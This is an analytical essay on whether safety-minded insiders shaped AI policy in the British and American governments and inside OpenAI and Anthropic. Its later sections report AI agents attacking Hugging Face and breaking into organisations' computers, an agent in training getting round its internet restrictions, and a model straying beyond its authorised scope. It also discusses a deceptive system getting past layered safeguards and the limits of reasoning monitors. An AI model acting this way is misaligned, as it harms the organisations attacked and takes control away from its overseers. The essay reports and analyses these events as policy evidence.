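In March 2023 a British government white paper on AI briefly dismissed existential risk as high in impact but low in probability. In April the government created a Foundation Model Taskforce, largely to give Britain its own AI capabilities. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the Financial Times about a race towards "God-like AI", became its chair in June, and its emphasis moved to safety. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reports that it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute and Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It is now called the AI Security Institute.

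Several of the people involved were safety-minded or close to those who were. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring, as Time reported, and was Sunak's representative for the summit. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, was also part of the taskforce, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023). In the civil service, Nitarshan Rajkumar worked for two years on the institute, the summit and a national computing programme for AI research. When Rajkumar left in August 2024, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen, and Clifford said few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress, as quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

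Britain would probably still have had a taskforce without safety-minded people, because the government created one before Hogarth arrived. Sunak traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He recalls them saying that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. But that meeting took place in May, a month after the taskforce began. People who knew about the meeting have said that Sunak brought up the risks, and asked the executives why they had signed a declaration, organised by a campaign group, that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

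Company heads, campaigners, journalists and advisers all pressed the same point on Sunak within a few months, while the public was discovering ChatGPT. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said at the time that groups like his had petitioned the government for years. He wasn't sure they had got any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. The insiders have a stronger claim to have influenced what the taskforce did, because a chair with other interests could have spent the same money on a British chatbot.

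They may also have helped the institute hire. It pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. People accept such a pay cut more readily if they think the work might prevent a disaster. In the delegation model, safety-minded candidates had the right aims (a small *b*) but perhaps less ability (a larger *v*). Here, their aims may have let the government hire more able people than it could otherwise have afforded.

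The institute survived the change of government in 2024. Jade Leung, one of its leaders, also advises Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. It has about 100 staff and £360 million of public money. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published its findings within six days of the model's announcement. Xander Davies, who leads its team of simulated attackers, says companies try to fix the problems the institute reports and then come back to it.

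However, the institute cannot order a company to do anything. Companies do not tell it how they train their models, and it shares much of its research only with selected agencies and firms. If a test suggested that a model might escape human control, the institute could warn the company and ministers, but somebody else would have to stop the release. Its staff have greatly improved what the British government knows. This is closer to the result Ngo wants than to Collman's idea of having the right people in power.

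### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards, and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The order covered many other subjects, but these parts mattered most to the AI safety community.

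Staff at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has long advised the American government, helped to write parts of the order, as Politico's reporter Brendan Bordelon explained to Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Matheny had left the White House to run RAND, and Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had also come from the administration. RAND's work on AI received money from Open Philanthropy, and some RAND employees worried that the think tank had become a vehicle for effective altruism. RAND said the funding did not influence its recommendations.

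The fullest list of evidence comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a September 2024 letter demanding documents from Matheny, Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

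That match suggests that the White House may have taken Alstott's ideas, but he may instead have recommended to senators what he already knew the White House was planning. He testified only six weeks before the order, when much of a document that long was probably already in draft.

Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without RAND. His White House had already published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, and it also persuaded frontier companies to let the government test their models, as Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* recounts. It is less clear whether the order would have required companies to report on their most powerful models without RAND. That was an unusual demand in 2023, and few people in Washington had worked out how to write it. Insiders who arrive with a finished draft can greatly influence a text that overworked officials must complete quickly.

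Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it, and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and some joined the AI industry.

In May 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's team was close to adopting many Biden-era policies on AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump then backed away from signing the planned order after lobbying by David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, says Elon Musk also lobbied Trump, and describes the version Trump later issued as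 gutted, with softer requirements.

The return of these policies could be evidence for either route. Biden's insiders may have left a template for officials to copy, or Mythos may have made the case for testing so obvious that officials didn't need one. What happened next is easier to interpret. Sacks had recently worked in the White House and the president still listened to him, so he was also using insider influence, but in the opposite direction. Ngo had predicted this kind of competition.

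### Paul Christiano and the American institute

Biden's order also led to a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. He had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, and had founded a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Critics focused on his beliefs. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* complained that the government had fast-tracked him into the job, and treated the appointment as part of a pattern of influence by effective altruists.

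Christiano comes about as close as any appointee to Collman's rare combination, since he worries about loss of control and is an expert on it. His post may hardly have required the usual choice between a competent official and a safety-minded one. In 2024 most people who knew how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities worked either at AI companies or in the AI safety community. A department that refused to hire from the community would have had to rely on the companies or on people with less experience. The appointment alone does not show how much he changed, because the institute would also have tested models under another head.

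The institute continued after the order ended. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". It is much smaller than its British counterpart. It will receive about $10 million this year, compared with £360 million for the British institute, although the British figure may cover a longer period.

Trump's officials had to either keep or drop the rule that companies must report on their models, but they could keep a team of testers and give it different work. Testing models for hacking ability is useful to an administration that cares about national security and dislikes talk of AI safety. That flexibility probably helped both institutes survive. But an institute can survive by giving up the work its founders cared about most, so its survival is weak evidence that they succeeded.

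### The case for invisible work

Charbel-Raphael, of the French group CeSIA, believes most of what matters in AI policy never becomes public. About 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. He guesses perhaps 90% of policy work inside administrations is equally hard to see. He therefore thinks the AI safety community invests too much in research papers and public argument and too little in helping officials.

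He describes three ways of dealing with an official. An adviser using the "bazooka" delivers a prepared message regardless of what the official needs. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The help might be a short note, an introduction, or a reminder that another official document already describes an issue in a certain way, so the official can repeat that description without political risk. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the assistant's real concern. By then the assistant has become a trusted "advisor", and the official is ready to listen to the prepared message.

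The blunt "bazooka" approach tempts people who think time is short. Charbel-Raphael considers it acceptable with legislators, because there are hundreds of them and a bad meeting alienates only one. But in the executive branch perhaps three or four people matter, and they all know one another. Suppose each blunt meeting has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of offending the listener. A campaigner who met 300 members of parliament would still be on good terms with about 210. With four connected advisers, the chance of offending at least one is 76%, and the others would hear about it.

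Another reason he prefers the executive, at least in France, is that the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does and what position France takes abroad, while the main legislation comes from the European Union. He therefore values two or three well-briefed advisers more than a parliament of sympathisers. International bodies such as the G7 also work mostly through executives, and even a strong law depends on officials willing to enforce it. The American city employees whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed would probably agree, since they ranked a leader's priorities above evidence or money.

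He does not claim that this holds everywhere. A campaign like ControlAI's makes more sense in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act. With three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to briefing French legislators. He also mentions Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law on frontier AI, as a single legislator who achieved a great deal.

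To show how much invisible work matters, he asks who was responsible for a long list of outcomes. They include:

- persuading Sunak that AI was dangerous, and setting the British institute's agenda
- adding rules on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act
- negotiating the 2024 Seoul commitments, which led most leading companies to publish safety frameworks
- creating a channel for whistleblowers at the EU's AI Office
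- briefing the American administration after Mythos

Charbel-Raphael says that CeSIA had no part in the vast majority of these, and that he doesn't know who contributed to many of them. He is sure, though, that they did not happen by luck. That confidence is hard to justify for outcomes whose history he doesn't know. Governments and companies had their own reasons for some of them. For example, a company might publish a safety framework in the hope of avoiding a stricter law.

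His claims about CeSIA are smaller and easier to believe. Besides writing the section on AI behaviour for UNESCO, it helped draft the questions for frontier companies in the G7's reporting scheme, and made sure they covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a model's risks would become unreasonable. Companies will answer in public, so anyone can check whether the questions produce useful information.

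### What insiders may be unable to do

Access depends on who is in office. Charbel-Raphael calls this one of the strongest objections to his approach, and he largely accepts it. An adviser's influence can end with an election, whereas a legislature or a public movement changes slowly and is harder for one hostile government to undo. France elects a new president in 2027, so CeSIA may soon lose its contacts there. He also concedes that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to cooperate through the end of 2028. He responds that people with access to the White House should prioritize work there, but this helps only people who already have that access.

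The British and American cases suggest another answer, which is to use temporary access to build something that will last. Hogarth and his colleagues had about a year before Sunak lost power, and left an organisation with staff, money and working relationships with companies. RAND mostly contributed text, which Trump cancelled with a signature. But the British parties agreed about AI far more than the American ones, so an equally good institute might have fared worse in Washington.

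Insiders also tend to ask only for what officials already find acceptable. One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures of success is how often official documents use CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials adopt the recommendations they were already prepared to accept, so a high count may mean that the adviser has adapted to the government. Charbel-Raphael takes this seriously and warns that a trusted adviser who never states the real risks becomes a sycophant. But he replies that modest requests, such as mandatory incident reporting, have a real chance of passing, and that campaigners who want a complete halt sometimes neglect them.

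That reply depends on modest measures being effective in combination. If four safeguards each fail 20% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all four fail together only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). Charbel-Raphael acknowledges that an AI system capable enough to get past one safeguard by deception may get past the others in the same way. If there is a 10% chance that a system can do this to all four, the chance of total failure is at least 10%, more than sixty times higher. He thinks the failures of audits, release thresholds and liability rules should be less closely related, because some are political and others legal or technical. He also hopes that one of the safeguards will catch a system misbehaving, which could create the political will for stronger measures. People who share Collman's fears would answer that safeguards are least likely to catch the systems that most need to be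 caught.

A colleague told him that outside pressure may deserve the credit he gives to insiders. He partly agrees that English-language press coverage of AI risk opened many doors, but says that "someone still had to walk through them". Outside and inside work can also help each other. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French people favoured red lines for AI by nine to one, and he uses it in private meetings to assure advisers that they can support such limits without political risk.

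A reader who works in French AI policy raised a different problem. Critics point out mistakes in public campaigns, but nobody corrects a bad private briefing. If only three or four advisers matter, one clumsy organisation could spoil relations with them for all the others, which might never learn why officials had stopped replying.

### Who gets the credit?

Almost everyone who describes insiders' influence has something to gain from making it look large or small. Fellowships and policy groups benefit from making it look large because they need donors and recruits. Cruz had a political reason to present RAND as the hidden author of Biden's order, while RAND had a reason to call its work routine advice. A safety-minded donor and a hostile senator may agree that insiders were powerful, but their agreement is weak evidence because the claim helps them both. Hogarth's and Clifford's praise of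 Rajkumar deserves more weight because they worked with him, though people rarely criticize a departing colleague harshly.

Success stories can also credit insiders for decisions they didn't influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 safety-minded people work in 100 government offices, one in each, and that five of those offices adopt important AI rules for reasons unrelated to them. Each of the five will still have an insider who attended the meetings and commented on the drafts. Anyone collecting success stories will find those five and probably won't hear from the other 95.

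Drafts are better evidence than recollections. Comparing the UNESCO drafts from before and after CeSIA added its section would show exactly what changed. If RAND or the White House released the drafts of section 4, the same comparison would show how much of it came from RAND. The documents that the Washington Examiner obtained show who paid Buchanan, but not what he changed.

The evidence is therefore best for the smallest achievements. CeSIA can probably prove that it added a section to a report, but nobody can yet say whether the report will affect any company. The decision to turn Britain's taskforce towards safety mattered much more, but at least half a dozen people and groups could plausibly claim to have caused it. British government files normally become public after twenty years, so in 2043 historians may be able to look for evidence of who did.

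## What have safety-minded people achieved inside AI companies?

People inside an AI company, unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, can stop the release of a dangerous model. Researchers see a model's faults long before outsiders do, directors can dismiss the chief executive, and founders set the company's purpose. Supporters of insider influence expect safety-minded people in these posts to notice danger early, argue for caution, and use their authority if they can't persuade others.

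Companies have tested this theory for longer than governments have. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), fear of losing control of AI was one reason for OpenAI's creation in 2015. Shane Legg gave talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI hoping to build a more cautious company.

### The OpenAI board in 2023

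OpenAI's founders tried to make caution part of its legal structure. The company was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors had a duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, sided with three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In public the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting that Altman had allegedly made one director believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that Sutskever had listed 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives.

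About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

The board had the legal right to act. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in its employees, who could have moved to Microsoft within a week and built the same technology there with no nonprofit above them. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a high price. The directors explained so little that employees who might have supported them had almost no basis for doing so. The board had authority without legitimacy in Ngo's sense, because the people whose cooperation it needed did not accept that it should decide.

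Safety-minded employees did not unite behind the board either, even though its firing of Altman was the strongest use of insider influence anyone had attempted. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on the dangers of advanced AI, appear not to have signed the letter, though Leike separately called on the board to resign. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalls that several senior safety researchers pushed hard to bring Altman back because they feared losing their own influence if he went.

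The directors acted over Altman's honesty, not a dangerous model, so the crisis was not a clean test of whether a board can act on safety grounds. Directors might keep more of their staff if they could show them that a particular system had tried to escape control. They would still need to prepare the evidence, the explanation and a replacement chief executive before the vote.

### The departures of 2024

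By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer. The company had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks. Sutskever and Leike, who left that month, had led the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and spread its work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that they did not yet know when new models would meet their safety bar, and that they would accept delays.

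Few others who left spoke so freely. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The promise was secret, so outsiders could mistake silence for approval. Kokotajlo gave up his equity so he could criticise the company. After journalists revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

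The departures may also have embarrassed OpenAI into creating a Safety and Security Committee, which the board formed later that month. Fortune (2024) described the committee as having the same task as the team Altman had just dismantled. It could only make recommendations, and OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of the four directors leading it, so the man the researchers had criticised would help review his own decisions.

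### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic takes insider influence further than any other company because its founders built the company on that strategy. They reasoned that somebody would build very powerful AI anyway, so the most careful people should be among the first to do so. A company with leading models can study dangers that appear only in such models, show that safeguards are affordable, and speak to governments with authority, but it also has to keep up with its rivals.

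That last condition weakened Anthropic's best-known promise. In 2023 the company adopted a policy under which it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The exception applies when the promise would have mattered most, because companies are most likely to take shortcuts in a close race.

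Anthropic can answer that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful competitor takes its place. This is consistent with its founding argument, but the same argument could have justified not making the promise in 2023. People who joined or funded Anthropic because of that promise relied on a commitment the company later concluded it could not keep.

Anthropic's founders have made some sacrifices, as in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Ngo, now one of the company's sharpest critics, credits it with standing up to the Trump administration and with not releasing its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

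### Ngo's charge against safety researchers

Ngo left OpenAI in 2024. In August 2026 he published *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, an essay on what safety researchers had done at the three companies over the previous decade. He argues that they did a great deal to make AI more powerful while believing, or telling themselves, that they were making it safer. He calls people's tendency to bring about the opposite of what they say they want "pessimization".

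His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, Leike and others developed it at OpenAI and DeepMind as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. It also made chatbots much more useful. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Several safety researchers also worked on WebGPT, which let a model look things up online, partly because they hoped this would make it more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

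Ngo tells similar stories about the other companies. At DeepMind, senior scientists paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and started work on one. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led OpenAI's effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, arguing in part that safety research needed more capable models. Anthropic's first paper later described building a general assistant as a way to study how to make one helpful, honest and harmless.

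Researchers often defended this work by warning of an "overhang". If companies hold back while chips and data improve, somebody may later combine everything at once and cause a sudden, dangerous jump. Christiano wrote that "increased LM [language model] investment now will significantly slow down progress later". Ngo replied that earlier work usually lets people do more later. He also noticed people using the same defence for one ingredient of progress after another, each time assuming some other ingredient would remain scarce.

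Altman also used a version of this argument, telling Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help prevent an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

Christiano disputes part of this history because he thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, pointed out to Ngo that the comparison with the larger model probably exaggerates how good the small model was, because the small model had learned to please the same people who judged it. After readers sent him contrary evidence, Ngo withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an important paper.

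Ngo also does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He rejects the journalist Karen Hao's view that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, so by his account others would eventually have built them. He has stronger evidence about how safety researchers behaved. Nearly all of them avoided criticising their employers, so a funder or new recruit could not tell researchers who thought the company was safe from those who were afraid to say otherwise.

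He includes himself, saying that he joined OpenAI partly for the prestige, that fear of offending its executives governed many of his actions there, and that he often made excuses for the company. He recently found that he had once downvoted a post questioning the community's silence about AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Readers asked in 2024 how his job might be affecting his advice, and this account gives part of the answer.

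### The case for staying

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who work inside AI companies, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from October 2026, that "those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else". They called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense against things going wrong".

All three had worked on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, which is one of the best ways to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Tomek Korbak had helped find out why this was becoming harder with OpenAI's newest models. He was also METR's main technical contact when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face in July. METR published how many agents had taken part and how they had worked together, which an outside investigator could hardly have learned without help from people inside the company.

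Irving defends safety work in companies more cautiously. He has written that this work improves safety but also speeds up AI. He wrote that the arguments for accepting this tradeoff are often correct, but "I found them uneasy to live in day to day". He now works for Britain's AI Security Institute.

The best evidence that insiders have changed a decision is Zico Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that its requests for more information had delayed others, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. He reported no pushback from the company.

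Kolter is describing his own committee, but he was testifying in court about formal requests that OpenAI should be able to document. We don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI made them safer in the meantime. The committee's record is weaker elsewhere. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about it.

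### A petition, a resignation and an essay

In July 2026 employees circulated a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 people at OpenAI signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. They say Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development to a speed that safety work can match. Amodei used it in the title of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Altman repeated it when he agreed. Insiders clearly supplied the language, but it is harder to show that they also gave the two chief executives their motive for endorsing pacing, because by September both had to explain why their own companies' agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

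Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He said that his company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Weeks earlier, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push AI forward. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon left, but he had probably started preparing it before then.

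Some people urged other worried employees not to follow Coxon in resigning. One proposal was for them to stay but stop working, campaign inside the company and give away their salaries. Ngo objected that colleagues and outsiders can't easily check what someone who stays is doing, whereas everyone can see a resignation. An employee who began by refusing to work could also drift back into the job. He added that strikers go without pay, but these employees would still be collecting very large salaries.

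In his essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He immediately committed Anthropic to having the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A founder who controls a leading company can apparently get a rival to make a promise within hours or days, which no petition had done. This is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's founding theory, although OpenAI later carried out its promise on narrower terms.

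### What caused the pauses?

The companies also stopped some of their own work. The table draws on *Not For Private Gain*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), and September 2026 reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Decision | What came before it | Possible contribution of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI paused some training and testing | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its new model, GPT-6 Astra, approached the company's "critical" level for hacking | OpenAI's existing safety framework called for a halt to development at that level |
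| August: Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training | Its models had broken into three organisations | Its leaders already accepted the case for caution |
| September: OpenAI paused most work that let its best models use tools | An agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September | Unknown |
| September: OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Staff designed and ran the tests |

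Safety-minded people had held posts at both companies for years, but each decision came shortly after an incident or a worrying test result. These events explain the timing better than the insiders do. Meta provides a rough comparison. Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, but he said in September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Even a company without safety-minded founders may stop when its systems cause embarrassment or legal danger.

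Insiders may still have affected how the companies responded. Someone at OpenAI had already defined "critical" in writing, so executives had a threshold to apply in August. But the framework did not specify the safeguards that a critical model would need. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain found that the company was instead improvising them for Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

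Outside pressure explains the August pauses less well than it explains what came later. Lawmakers had begun asking questions, but no American regulator had ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training. By November, OpenAI had signed the White House accord and California had sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

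### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI testing for the American government. Few people are better qualified to test whether an expert director who is worried about AI safety can change a company.

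He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which had become much stronger since 2024. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring in October 2025, and they demanded concessions. Under the terms published by Delaware News (2025), the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When directors of the commercial company decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain reports that this rule covers everything the committee's members decide.

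Outside pressure may have created Christiano's seat as well. The same agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, made Christiano a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the requirement, several weeks before the deadline. But the attorneys general did not choose him, and OpenAI could have appointed someone less worried about safety.

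In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he fears AI systems will soon do AI research by themselves, and that each generation will then build a better one too quickly for anyone to control. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He is joining the board because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". He thinks a company can slow down when necessary, share evidence about dangers and help set common standards without waiting for a law, though he believes governments will eventually have to coordinate too.

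Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these figures are rough and subjective. If the first year passes safely, they imply a risk of about 11.5% over the following two (the remaining 11 points divided by 0.96), or nearly 6% a year. A director who cut the three-year risk by even a tenth of a percentage point would therefore do an enormous amount of good, which explains why someone with Christiano's beliefs would take the seat. Ngo distrusts such reasoning because it could justify taking almost any influential job.

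Ngo objected publicly to the appointment. He could not find any criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, although Christiano was writing prolifically at the time. In the new statement, Ngo noticed a warning about losing control of the world but only excitement about OpenAI itself. He expected Christiano's main effect would be to help the company deflect criticism, unless Christiano made strong commitments to honesty and showed he was willing to be fired for it. Ngo resigned his membership of Constellation, an office shared by several AI safety groups, because he thought Christiano's outlook dominated its strategy.

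Parts of this criticism seem too harsh. Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. Newspapers reported his statement as a warning from inside, and Raj's headline cited a board member as saying the firm was not doing enough. Ngo himself called Christiano a brilliant researcher and far more morally serious than the executives at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Christiano signed OpenAI's standard agreement when he left in 2021 and did not mention it publicly for years. He says he holds no OpenAI shares.

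The limits of the post may matter more than his character. Committee members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that they had their own staff, so they must rely largely on the company for information. The power to halt a release also comes late if the danger arises during training or testing, as it did with Hugging Face, or during the automated research that Christiano fears most. The committee also oversees development, and "safeguards" might include stopping a training run, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how far this authority extends.

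Christiano remains an adviser at the American government's AI testing centre, but because he is now an OpenAI director, he will take no part in evaluating any model or in anything involving OpenAI. The government has lost one of its best experts on the work it most needed him for. If OpenAI would otherwise have picked a director half as useful, that loss could easily cancel the gain from appointing him.

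About three weeks after Christiano joined, the press reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, attributed the decision to the company's safety standards. There is no public evidence that Christiano influenced the decision. The committee might have insisted on it, or the executives might have read the same test results and decided by themselves.

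### The October firings

At the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says managers told him they were firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong, and that a guard then walked him out. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI denies this. It said publicly that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

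Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. The three admit that Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive, though they say she did so by accident and reported it within minutes. They also say the rules for working with outside investigators were still being written during the Hugging Face inquiry. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, colleagues who don't know what is allowed have a reason to talk less to outsiders. The researchers reported that former colleagues had already become afraid to speak.

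The three addressed their letter to the committee Christiano had just joined, among others, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, which they had feared it would drop. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot. The firings did not end the company's work with METR, but the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised.

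Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that Altman had pledged employee-like access. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

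If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators OpenAI invited in to look for problems, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An unlisted researcher therefore can't discuss a concern with Apollo in depth without the company knowing. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

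### How a job changes people

Part of the change comes from critics leaving, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a safety team has 100 people, 40 of them deeply critical of the company. If half of the critics and a tenth of the others leave each year, and nobody replaces them, only 10 critics and about 49 others remain after two years, and the critics' share falls from 40% to 17%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The superalignment team announced a grant programme in December 2023, and Transformer found that only three of ten people who had worked on it were still at the company the following May.

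Pay affects who stays and what they are willing to believe. One reader of *What just happened?* said he could probably earn ten times his income by helping to make AI more capable, but thought the money was obviously not worth a greater risk of dying. Another doubted that most people could keep turning down that kind of money. He thought they would sincerely come to believe that a well-paid job was harmless or even helpful, and that being intelligent would only help them justify it better. Some people do resist. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested.

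Fear of losing access influences even people who don't care about money. Each time a safety researcher considers objecting, keeping quiet preserves the chance to object to something more important later. The same reasoning applies the next time, so the researcher may never use that influence. In the delegation model, evidence gradually moved a competent official's aims closer to the group's, but a safety-minded insider's aims can gradually move away from them, and the group that placed the insider may be the last to notice.

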